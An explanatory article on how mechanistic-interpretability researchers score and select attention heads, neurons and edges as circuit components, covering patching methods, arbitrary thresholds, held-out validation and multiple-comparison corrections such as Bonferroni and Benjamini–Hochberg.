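# Statistical reliability of circuit components selected by thresholds

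## How heads, neurons and edges are selected as parts of a circuit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research, try to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computation. They often choose one narrow behaviour of a language model, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the small set of internal parts that produces it, called a circuit. To find a circuit, they score every candidate part for how much it affects the behaviour, then keep the parts whose scores pass a threshold. Because the scores come from a limited number of test prompts and there can be tens of thousands of candidates, some parts may pass by chance. How often that happens, and what researchers should do about it, depends on how they score and select the parts.

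### The parts of a model and the IOI task

Most language models are transformers. A transformer passes text, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), through a stack of layers and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is made up of neurons. An attention head moves information between positions in the text, for example from an earlier name to the last word. Neurons transform the information at a single position. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which all later parts take as input. An edge is the connection from one part's output to a later part's input. A component is anything a researcher can select, whether a head, a neuron, a learned feature or an edge.

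GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers study most, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Its number of edges depends on how detailed the graph is. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a coarser graph with 2,041 edges, while *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component a separate copy at every token position and counts roughly 590,000. A figure such as "1% of the edges" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which graph it refers to.

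The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Working backwards from the output, they identified a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect the repeated name, others shift later heads' attention away from it, and a group of "name movers" copies the remaining name to the output.

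### One patch, and the score it yields

Most importance scores are based on activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on a contrasting prompt. The following example is for a single head on the IOI task, with the contrasting prompt that Hanna and colleagues use.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
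2. Change the second "John" to "Sally". No name repeats any more, so "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. Run the model on this corrupted prompt and save every component's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the chosen head's output with the saved one and let the later layers compute from there.
4. Subtract the clean logit difference from the new one.

Suppose the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.9. The head's effect on this prompt is then −0.6, and the head evidently carried some of the information about which name repeats. An effect of zero is harder to interpret, because the head may do nothing for the task or other heads may have compensated for the damage. Wang and colleagues found such compensating heads in GPT-2 small. These "backup" name movers copy the name only after an experimenter has disabled the regular ones.

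Variants of this experiment can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes "noising", the procedure above, from "denoising", which inserts a clean output into the corrupted run. Noising shows which components the behaviour needs, while denoising shows which are enough to restore it. If two heads can each do a job alone, noising either one changes nothing, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the job needs both heads, noising either one disrupts the answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it. Ablation needs no second prompt, because it replaces the component's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Zero ablation gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual level of the output they receive, so they used averages instead.

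The corrupted prompt also determines what a patch can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that replacing the names in an IOI sentence locates components that carry the identity of the names, while swapping the two people's roles locates components that carry the identity or position of the recipient. A component that responds to neither change will show no effect when patched, even if the model cannot do the task without it.

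One patch describes only one pair of prompts, so researchers repeat it over many pairs and use the average result as the component's importance score. Averaging can hide a component's effects, since a head that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half scores about zero. Other components have consistently negative effects. Wang and colleagues found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer first, then head), that consistently push against the right answer. A rule that took only the most helpful edges would drop such components, so Hanna and colleagues select edges by absolute score.

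Patching every edge in turn is slow. On 1,000 prompts, 32,491 edges require more than 32 million runs of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. For an edge from component u to component v, in the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the estimate is

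(z′ − z) · g

where z is u's output on the clean prompt, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient: how steeply the loss (the task metric with its sign reversed) changes as v's input changes. This is a straight-line approximation, and it goes wrong where the true response curves. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with true patching effects and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), although EAP's ranking still recovered circuits that researchers had previously found by hand. A flat gradient at the clean prompt causes a particular problem, since it yields a score near zero for an edge that may matter a good deal. Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) on a line between the corrupted and the clean input.

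### Selection as estimation

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put this procedure into the terms of ordinary statistics. Let S(x, x′) be a component's effect on one clean prompt x with its corrupted partner x′. The quantity of interest is the population mean

μ = E[S(x, x′)],

the average effect over the whole distribution of prompts that exhibit the behaviour. Nobody can run all of those prompts. A researcher has n pairs and computes the sample mean

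Ŝ = (1/n) Σ S(xᵢ, x′ᵢ).

A selection rule is then applied to all the sample means, with settings such as a cutoff or a target size, to give a set of components. This set is the circuit, so the circuit depends on the model, the prompts that happened to be sampled and the settings.

The standard error of Ŝ, its typical distance from μ, is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts divided by √n. Take two edges with true mean effects of 0.10 and 0.09, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 50 prompts, the standard error is about 0.07, seven times the gap between the edges. If the two errors are independent, the weaker edge has the higher estimate 46% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, this still happens about one time in three. An edge with a true mean of 1.0 would almost never rank below these two, since its mean is fourteen standard errors from zero even with 50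 prompts. Sampling error therefore mainly affects the selection of components close to the threshold, and its overall effect depends on how many there are. Méloux and colleagues found that real circuits changed substantially when they resampled the prompts.

### The thresholds in use

The simplest rule is a fixed cutoff. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy a fact out of a long document. They hid a sentence in unrelated text, asked the model about it, and scored each head by the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copied. A token counted as copied if the head attended to it most strongly when the model produced it. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and labelled every head above 0.1 a "retrieval head". They give no reason for choosing 0.1 beyond saying that such a head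 copies 10% of the time. The distribution of scores gives the choice some support, since 45% to 73% of heads scored exactly zero and only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1. A later experiment on an additional set of tests also supports it. Disabling the 50 top-scoring heads pushed every model's score below 50, while disabling random heads did much less. But that experiment disabled the heads as a group, so it gives little information about an individual head just above the cutoff.

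A percentage rule fixes the number of components selected rather than the score they must reach. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, scored the MLP neurons of six models on 46 tasks by attribution patching and kept the top 0.1% for each task. They grouped the tasks by the brain network each draws on in humans, and found that the selected neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% within groups and 3.0% between them. The pattern persisted when they repeated the analysis with cutoffs from 0.05% to 5%. This is a reasonable defence of the 0.1% cutoff for comparing groups of tasks, but it does not show that any particular neuron was selected reliably, which the paper's main conclusion does not require.

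Top-k rules keep a fixed number of components whatever their scores, even if none has any effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a study of how misleading cues in a prompt sway a model's answer, patched heads one at a time, ranked them by how much of the effect each recovered, and kept the top 8 or 16 (7 in one model). The study then measured the selected heads' recovery on examples it had not used for the ranking, and compared it with random sets of the same size, which recovered 0.02 to 0.08 on average. This comparison shows that the list as a whole beats chance, but not whether the eighth head belongs on it. *Representations in Motion* (2026) avoids committing to one k by plotting the effect of patching the top k heads for every k from 1 to 30.

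A pruning threshold works differently, because each decision depends on earlier ones. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an algorithm that starts with the whole graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how much further the remaining graph's predictions move from the full model's. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree, averaged over the prompts. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes the edge and continues with the smaller graph. ACDC can therefore keep an edge because it has already deleted another that could have replaced it. In one of the paper's experiments, the order in which the algorithm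 visited the edges affected the result.

For their main IOI illustration, Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from a single template and a threshold of τ = 0.0575. All nine heads in the resulting circuit are among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. At τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges, including some that involve heads absent from Wang and colleagues' circuit. There is no principled reason to prefer either value. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC over a range of thresholds and judged the results across the whole range by how well they reproduced circuits from earlier work, which they describe as an imperfect reference. They also report that ACDC is very sensitive to its settings.

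Finally, a researcher can choose a circuit's size based on its faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues built circuits of increasing size, from 30 edges up to 1,000 or occasionally 2,000, and measured how much of the model's performance each one retained when they corrupted every edge outside it. They aimed for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of performance. They set a target for both size and performance because larger circuits tend to be more faithful but harder to understand, though the exact percentages are conventions.

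None of these thresholds is based on an estimate of how much the scores would vary on other prompts. Wu and colleagues come closest by noting that their average score settles after a few samples, but they do not use this observation to choose their threshold of 0.1.

### The statistical vocabulary

Statistics has standard tools for the problem of chance selection, and most of the proposals for improving circuit discovery draw on them.

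A null hypothesis is the claim that there is nothing to find, and a researcher tests a score against it. For a single component, the null might be that the population mean effect is zero. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) also states nulls for whole circuits, for instance that the share of random circuits a circuit outperforms at reproducing the model's behaviour is below a set threshold. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

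Testing many components makes false selections more likely. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had an effect on a task, a test at the 5% level would still flag about seven of them on average. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false selection among all the components tested. The Bonferroni correction controls this rate by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, and Shi and colleagues apply it when they test a circuit's edges for redundancy. The false discovery rate, a more lenient standard, is the expected share of false selections among the components selected. A list of 100 edges with a false discovery rate of 5% should contain about five false ones.

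Held-out prompts are prompts that were not used to select the components, such as the examples outside the ranking slice in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. The Jaccard index measures how much two selections agree. It is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits of 100 edges each share 50, their Jaccard index is one third, even though half of each circuit is shared.

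### Three ways a selection can mislead

Sampling error is the most familiar kind of error. A component can pass or miss the threshold because of which prompts the researcher happened to use. Using more prompts reduces this error, and the tools just defined are mainly for measuring or limiting it.

A selection can also include components whose effects are real but too small to matter. Suppose an edge changes the IOI logit difference by 0.02 on average, again with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.005, so the effect is four standard errors from zero and passes any ordinary significance test. But it is less than 1% of the model's average logit difference of 3.56. Adding prompts makes this problem worse because even smaller effects become significant. A researcher who wants only components that matter has to choose a minimum effect size,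 which a p-value cannot provide.

Selection also depends on the analyst's settings. The population mean μ is defined relative to a choice of corrupted prompts, metric and kind of patch, so changing any of these changes the quantity being estimated. The estimation method can also change which heads are selected. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes a head in GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4, that ranks 7th on the IOI task by true patching effect and 27th by the gradient approximation. A rule that keeps the top 20 heads would therefore include it under the first method and drop it under the second. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports a wider gap. For each of nine tasks, it took the ten heads that ranked highest on a routing score and checked whether they were among the 100 heads, out of 1,024, with the largest patching effects. Of the 90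 selections, 32 were in the top 100 in one version of the model and 39 in another. Chance would give about nine, so the two measures are related, but most of the selected heads were outside the top 100.

The choice of retrieval heads also depends on the score used. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, applied the same 0.1 cutoff to a simplified version of the score and compared the selected heads with those from a stricter version. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two lists had a Jaccard index of 0.22, which for lists of equal length means that they shared a little over a third of their heads. Running more prompts would probably not make such lists more similar, because it would make each score's own ranking more stable.

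## The case for relying on large effects that hold on fresh prompts

Researchers who select components with an arbitrary cutoff often test them afterwards on held-out prompts. They compare the components' effect with that of randomly chosen components, usually the same number from the same layers. If the selected components have a much larger effect, chance is an unlikely explanation, and it may matter little whether the cutoff was 0.1 or 0.15.

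This is more a working practice than a stated position. None of the papers discussed here argues that thresholds are harmless in general, and some warn against inferring too much from the checks. Similar checks are now built into *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery. It can test whether a circuit works when everything outside it is ablated, whether different random samples of prompts give similar circuits, and whether a circuit found on one task also works on a related one.

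Sampling error can push the score of a component with no effect over a threshold, but only by a limited amount. If none of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small had any effect, and the errors were independent and roughly normal, the highest-scoring edge would typically be a little over four standard errors above zero. The strong edge in the earlier example was fourteen standard errors above zero with only 50 prompts. A large enough effect therefore stands out even from a very long list of candidates. A component selected for its high score has probably also had some luck on the prompts that produced the score, and testing it on held-out prompts addresses this problem.

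### The heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task

Huang (2026) applied both checks to GPT-2 small in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* In the copying task, the model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should produce the fourth. Huang generated 200 such prompts and split them into a discovery half and a held-out half before computing any head's effect.

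On the discovery half, Huang set the output of each of the 144 heads to zero in turn and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Accuracy would have been a poor measure because the model gets 99.5% of the prompts right, and zeroing a head can lower the model's confidence without changing any answer. Huang then tested the five heads with the largest drops on the held-out half.

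The heads' effects were very stable, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974 between their rankings on the two halves. Ablating the five selected heads one at a time, rather than together, had an average effect of 0.412 nats on the held-out half (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), enough to cut the probability of the right word by about a third. Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and none reached 0.412. Another 1,000 sets, drawn from the same layers as the selected heads, averaged 0.051 nats, and none came close to 0.412. Random controls don't always agree as these two do. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports a set of heads that beat every random set matched on both layer and attention, but not every set matched on layer alone.

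Huang does not report the five heads' effect on the discovery half, so the paper does not show how much the effect shrank on fresh prompts. The drop was probably small. Judging by the held-out interval, an average for five heads over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03 nats, so luck is unlikely to have added much to an effect of this size. The released result files contain every head's effect on both halves, which would show the actual drop.

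It is less clear whether the five heads matter for copying in particular. Huang also ablated them on simple addition, where GPT-2 small never gives the right answer but still assigns it some probability. The damage to addition was 0.273 nats, two thirds of the damage to copying. The difference of 0.139 nats was larger than for most random sets, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the procedure with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. Ablating the selected heads again did more damage than ablating either kind of random set, but the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

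Huang repeated the original procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller model from the same family, and the main result held. The selected heads were also more important for copying than for addition (p = 0.001).

| Huang's measurements (effects in nats) | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 144 | 72 |
| Rank correlation between the two halves | 0.974 | 0.957 |
| Held-out effect of the top five heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
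| Held-out effect of random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Held-out effect of random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Copying effect minus addition effect, top five heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying effect minus addition effect, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |

### New cues, training runs and datasets

Huang's held-out prompts differ from the discovery prompts only in wording. *Many Biases, One Circuit* includes a harder test, with four kinds of misleading cue: the user suggests a wrong answer, the conversation shows the model already choosing one, the prompt mentions something irrelevant about one, or a sample question carries a wrong label. The researchers ranked heads on three kinds of cue, then patched the top eight on prompts with the fourth. This restored the correct answer in 81% to 98% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B, depending on which kind of cue they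 had left out. Patching random sets of eight heads restored it in an average of 1% to 6% of cases.

These figures are hard to explain by chance selection, although each is based on only 32 to 40 prompts. Some of those prompts may also share a question with a prompt used for the ranking and differ only in the cue, so the set was not entirely fresh. In the paper's main test on all four cues together, two of every ten test items for Llama had also been used to select the heads.

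Random controls have also given consistent results across repeated training runs of the same model. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 128-head model from six different random seeds, and each time it learned to recall a codeword from earlier in a short text. Xu selected heads by how varied their outputs became during training, without using the correct answers. In one run, ablating the four selected heads, all in the first layer, cut accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15, while ablating four other heads in that layer left it at 0.85. Xu reports that ablating matched random sets had almost no effect in any of the six runs.

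One of those runs also shows a weakness of random controls. Its selected heads were in the last two layers, and ablating them cut accuracy from 0.53 to 0.27. Ablating random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 0.52, so the selection passed the control. But when Xu ablated the four first-layer heads that had mattered in the other run, accuracy fell to 0.25. The selection had missed a group of heads at least as important as the one it found, and a control drawn only from the last two layers could not have included them.

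A single random set can also be unrepresentative. In Pythia 1B, a larger model, Xu's original random set raised accuracy on a copying task from 4% to 36%. Eight more random sets gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28%, and Xu could not find the reason. Huang's 1,000 draws are much safer, and they take almost no extra compute because they reuse effects already computed for single heads.

In *NeST* (2026), Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues measured how consistently the same components are selected. They looked for neurons involved in refusing harmful requests by training a linear classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by the neurons' activations. They kept neurons whose weight was more than three standard deviations above the average for their layer. When they retrained the classifier with a different random seed, the two sets of neurons had an average Jaccard index of 0.77 across ten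 models. When they switched to another dataset of harmful prompts, the index was 0.90. Both figures are far above what chance would give for such small selections. But the second comparison used the same harmless prompts, which probably raised the overlap. The classifier's weights also show only which neurons distinguish the two kinds of prompt, not which ones cause a refusal.

### Stable scores for the wrong quantity

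The strongest objection to relying on these checks comes from Huang's own study, which audited existing code for ablating attention heads in GPT-2 small. Each attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one long vector, then multiplies this vector by a matrix that mixes them. To ablate one head, a researcher has to zero its part of the vector before the multiplication. The code zeroed a slice of the same width after the multiplication, when every slice can contain contributions from all 12 heads, so it removed a little of each head's output instead of all of one head's.

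The scores from the faulty code were almost unrelated to the correct ones (r = 0.057 across the 144 heads), and the two lists of top five heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001, and the lists again shared no heads. Fresh prompts would probably not have exposed the mistake. The faulty code removes the same slice every time, so its scores should also be stable from one half of the prompts to the other, and its top five slices should also beat random ones. Neither check tests whether the code does what it is supposed to do. Huang does not report either comparison.

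Even the correct ablation may not measure what a reader would assume. This kind of copying is usually done by induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) lists five induction heads in GPT-2 small, all in layers 5 to 7, and reports that ablating a group of heads that includes them removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from context. None of the five is on Huang's list, which has four heads in the first two layers and one in the last.

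One explanation is that many later components depend on the early heads, so removing one of them disrupts almost any task, which fits the damage to addition. Another is that induction heads can stand in for each other, which would make each look unimportant when ablated alone. In Xu's first run, for example, removing any one head left accuracy at 0.60 or higher, but removing all four lowered it to 0.15. Zeroing a head also gives later layers inputs that did not occur in training, and Huang did not repeat the test with average outputs in place of zeros. Huang therefore claims only that the five heads have a replicated effect larger than that of matched controls, not that they do the copying.

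### Fresh prompts from the same template

Held-out prompts protect against luck in the choice of examples, but not against peculiarities that all the examples share. In Huang's prompts, the word to copy always comes four tokens before the last one. A head that always attended four tokens back, whatever the words were, would help on every prompt in both halves, so it would pass the held-out test and beat random heads even though it would be useless for copying in ordinary text.

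In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured how often such differences matter. They wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. For each version, they found a circuit with 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others, both from the same version and from a related one. They counted a failure only when faithfulness fell by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

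Of 136 pairs of versions across three models, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B, for recalling which object was in which box, had a faithfulness of 0.93 on held-out prompts about the first object in the list but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Testing only prompts about the first object would not have revealed this drop.

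The problem depends on the task. All nine pairs for sequence completion, the task closest to Huang's, worked in both directions, so Huang's result may well extend to other copying prompts. Subject–verb agreement appears to be much less uniform. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small. These circuits fell into two groups according to the prompts' templates, and the groups shared almost no edges.

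*Many Biases, One Circuit* leaves out a whole type of cue, which is better protection than splitting one template in half. But all four types of cue appear in multiple-choice questions. The researchers also tested the circuit on open trivia questions in which the user states a wrong belief. Patching its heads restored the correct answer in 15.6% of cases in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, where patching the best random set restored it in 5.4%.

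### Components near the cutoff

Even with a Spearman correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of Huang's data, the typical (root-mean-square) shift among the 144 heads was about nine places in the ranking. Many of these shifts are probably among heads with effects near zero, whose order hardly matters. Still, a rule that kept the top 20 heads might well select a somewhat different 20 from each half. Huang used only one split and did not check how much the top five would change under another.

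Beating random sets also does not show that the last head on the list belongs there. Four heads with a mean effect of 0.515 nats and a fifth with no effect would also average 0.412. *Many Biases, One Circuit* similarly reports that Llama's top two heads and Gemma's top three stayed the same whichever cue the researchers left out, but it does not report the same stability for the rest of the eight.

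The overlap between lists of safety neurons also leaves room for considerable change near the cutoff. For lists of equal length, a Jaccard index of 0.77 means that about 13% of each list changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the least stable model, the index was 0.63, so more than a fifth of each list changed when only the classifier's random seed was different. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to neurons that are redundant or close to the threshold. This is plausible, but the overlap figures alone cannot confirm it.

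The researchers wanted to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably, and did so by retraining only the selected neurons. With their cutoff of three standard deviations, the success rate of attempts to get around the models' safety training fell from 44.5% to 1.1%. A cutoff of two gave 0.5% and a cutoff of four gave 3.7%. All three cutoffs gave large improvements, so it matters little for this purpose which borderline neurons are included.

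Xu's results for copying show that changing the threshold can change which heads are selected without much changing the group's effect. Xu selected heads whose attention to the right earlier position was at least 50 times a uniform baseline, a cutoff first chosen for a different model. In Pythia 1B, this gave three heads, and ablating them reduced the number of correct answers on 2,000 prompts from 81 to five, a 94% drop. Lowering the cutoff to 30 gave six heads, and ablating them left one correct answer, a 99% drop. A cutoff of 10 gave eleven heads, and ablating them left none. Xu describes the six heads as the full causal circuit, but the evidence for including the three extra heads is a difference of only four correct answers.

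## The case for correcting for the number of components tested

Comparing a whole list of components with random sets gives little information about the last component on the list. Testing each component separately addresses this more directly, but the significance threshold has to reflect how many components the researcher tested.

At the 5% level, a test would flag about 7 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads even if none of them had any effect. It would likewise flag about 1,625 of the model's 32,491 edges, more than the 30 to 1,000 edges in most of the circuits that Hanna and colleagues built. The problem remains when some effects are real. If 500 edges mattered and the test found all of them, about 1,600 of the remaining 31,991 would also pass, so roughly three quarters of the selected edges would be false positives.

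Geneticists routinely test thousands of genes at once and have for decades corrected for the number of tests. Their methods differ in the kind of error they limit and in what they assume about how the scores are related.

### Bonferroni, Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli

These three corrections start from a p-value for each component, usually for the null hypothesis that its mean effect is exactly zero. A simple test divides the average effect by its standard error. For an edge with an average effect of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, the ratio is 1.4 with 50 prompts (p = 0.16) and 6.3 with 1,000 prompts (p < 10⁻⁹).

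The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff of 0.05 by the number of components tested, which gives about 0.00035 for 144 heads and about 0.0000015 for 32,491 edges. The probability that at least one inert component passes cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, so for 144 heads it is at most 144 × 0.05/144 = 0.05. This bound holds however the components' scores depend on one another, but strong correlation makes the correction stricter than necessary. If all 144 heads always had identical scores, there would in effect be one test, and a cutoff of 0.05 would be enough.

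A stricter cutoff requires more data. An edge with a true mean effect of 0.10 and the same standard deviation needs about 100 prompts for an even chance of passing an uncorrected test, about 320 after a correction for 144 tests, and about 580 after a correction for 32,491.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead of the chance of making even one false selection. For m components and a target rate q, it works as follows.

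1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest p-value the cutoff k × q / m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its cutoff.
4. Select the components with the k smallest p-values, including any that are above their own cutoffs.

If a researcher tests m components and selects every one with a p-value up to p, at most about m × p inert components will pass by chance. Dividing this number by k, the number selected, estimates the share of selected components that are inert. The formula keeps that estimate at or below q by requiring p to be at most k × q / m.

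Benjamini and Hochberg proved in 1995 that their procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below its target when the tests are independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the proof in 2001 to a form of positive dependence, in which a low p-value for an inert component makes low p-values elsewhere more likely. Components of a neural network may not meet either condition. For instance, two heads might serve the same function, with one contributing more on the prompts where the other contributes less. The false discovery rate often stays close to the target in such cases, but the proofs don't guarantee it.

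The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure controls the false discovery rate under any kind of dependence between tests. It follows the same steps as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure but divides every cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is 2.9 for 10 tests, 5.6 for 144 and 11 for 32,491, so the extra protection makes real effects much harder to detect.

The table applies these procedures to ten invented p-values at a level of 5%. The Bonferroni cutoff is 0.005 for all ten.

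| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Benjamini–Yekutieli cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

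Without correction, six components pass. Benjamini–Hochberg selects five, because the fifth-smallest p-value is the last one below its cutoff. If the fourth-smallest had been 0.022 instead of 0.018, it would have exceeded its cutoff, but the procedure would still have selected that component because the fifth passes. Bonferroni and Benjamini–Yekutieli each select two.

Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false share of selected components to 5% on average over many repetitions of the study. The share in any one list can differ from 5%, and among the five components selected here it can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. This limit suits a first screen, where later tests can catch a few mistakes. Bonferroni better suits a paper that describes the role of each selected head, because a single false head would make part of the description wrong.

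A correction also sets a minimum number of prompts. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) tested links between neurons in networks with seven or eight hidden neurons. For each link, Bleher suppressed one neuron on a set of inputs and used a rank-based test to see whether another neuron's activation changed by more than a small margin. With B inputs, the smallest p-value this test can give is 1/2^B. A link therefore needs at least 7 inputs to pass at the 1% level, and at least 13 after a Bonferroni correction for the larger network's 56 possible links. By the same formula, the corrected minimum for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges is only 20 prompts at the 5% level.

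Meeting this minimum is rarely enough. If a target neuron responds on only half of the inputs, Bleher estimates that a link needs about 70 inputs, not 13, for an even chance of passing. Bleher also tested groups of three or more neurons, but only if all the smaller links inside a group had passed, so losing a single link to the correction could remove many larger groups. Bleher corrected separately for each size of group, which does not limit the error rate over all sizes, input sets and networks together. Similarly, a study that corrects for the number of heads on each task but reports results for many tasks does not limit its error rate over all the tasks together.

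### A threshold that allows for correlated heads

Many heads read the same residual stream and run on the same prompts, so their scores are likely to be correlated. The max-statistic permutation test uses the data to account for this correlation instead of assuming the worst case. Wessel (2026) used this test in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* to select from the 208 heads in Gemma 2-2B.

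Wessel's prompts contained up to ten examples of three-word patterns, followed by one for the model to complete. In every prompt, the third word repeated either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). Wessel patched each head's output from one prompt into a contrasting prompt and recorded the change in the logit difference, using up to 200 pairs for each kind of contrast. The test then followed an earlier study of the same circuit.

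1. Average each head's scores over the pairs.
2. For each pair, reverse the sign of its scores with a probability of one half. This is equivalent to swapping the roles of the two prompts, so it should make no systematic difference to a head that has no effect.
3. Recompute every head's average and record only the largest of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of 5,000 times, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima.

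If no head has an effect, the highest real average should exceed this threshold only about 5% of the time, so the test controls the familywise error rate. Swapping two prompts changes the sign for all heads together, so heads whose scores rise and fall together still do so in the reshuffled data. This leaves fewer independent chances of a high maximum, so the threshold is lower. In the extreme case where the 208 heads formed 26 groups of eight, with identical scores within each group, the threshold would be about 2.9 standard errors, compared with 3.5 for independent heads. Bonferroni would require 3.5 in both cases.

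The version Wessel used has two drawbacks. It compares raw averages rather than averages divided by their standard errors, so a few heads with very variable scores can raise the threshold for all the others. A head with a small but steady effect might then fall below it. It also selects only heads with high positive averages, so it would miss heads that consistently make the right answer less likely, like the two that Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit.

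With ten examples in the prompt, 29 heads passed for at least one of the two rules. Each rule had its own 5% error rate, so the chance of at least one false head in the combined list could be as high as 10%, and separate tests for the circuit's three stages would raise it further. The list clearly contains heads that matter. Wessel added up the 29 heads' average outputs on ABA prompts, multiplied the sum by 25, and inserted the result into new prompts without examples. Accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 1% to 86%, while a random vector of the same size reduced it to zero.

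### Correction at two stages

A researcher can also use a lenient correction to draw up a shortlist, then test it on new data. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, did this for three Pythia models and two tasks in which the model must infer a rule from four labelled examples. On 192 prompts, Wang measured how much each head's direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples. The shortlist included the heads that passed a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 10%, and the 20 to 27 heads with the largest overall contributions, whether or not they were significant.

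This second route added heads with no statistical support, but they still had to pass the next stage. Wang tested the 20 to 30 heads on each shortlist with an intervention on new pairs of prompts and applied the same 10% correction. Across the six combinations of model and task, 111 selections passed, of which about 11 could be expected to be false. Wang then dropped every head whose effect was less than 5% of the change produced by switching to a different rule. The 81 remaining selections were 54 "writers" that support the right answer and 27 "cancellers" that oppose it.

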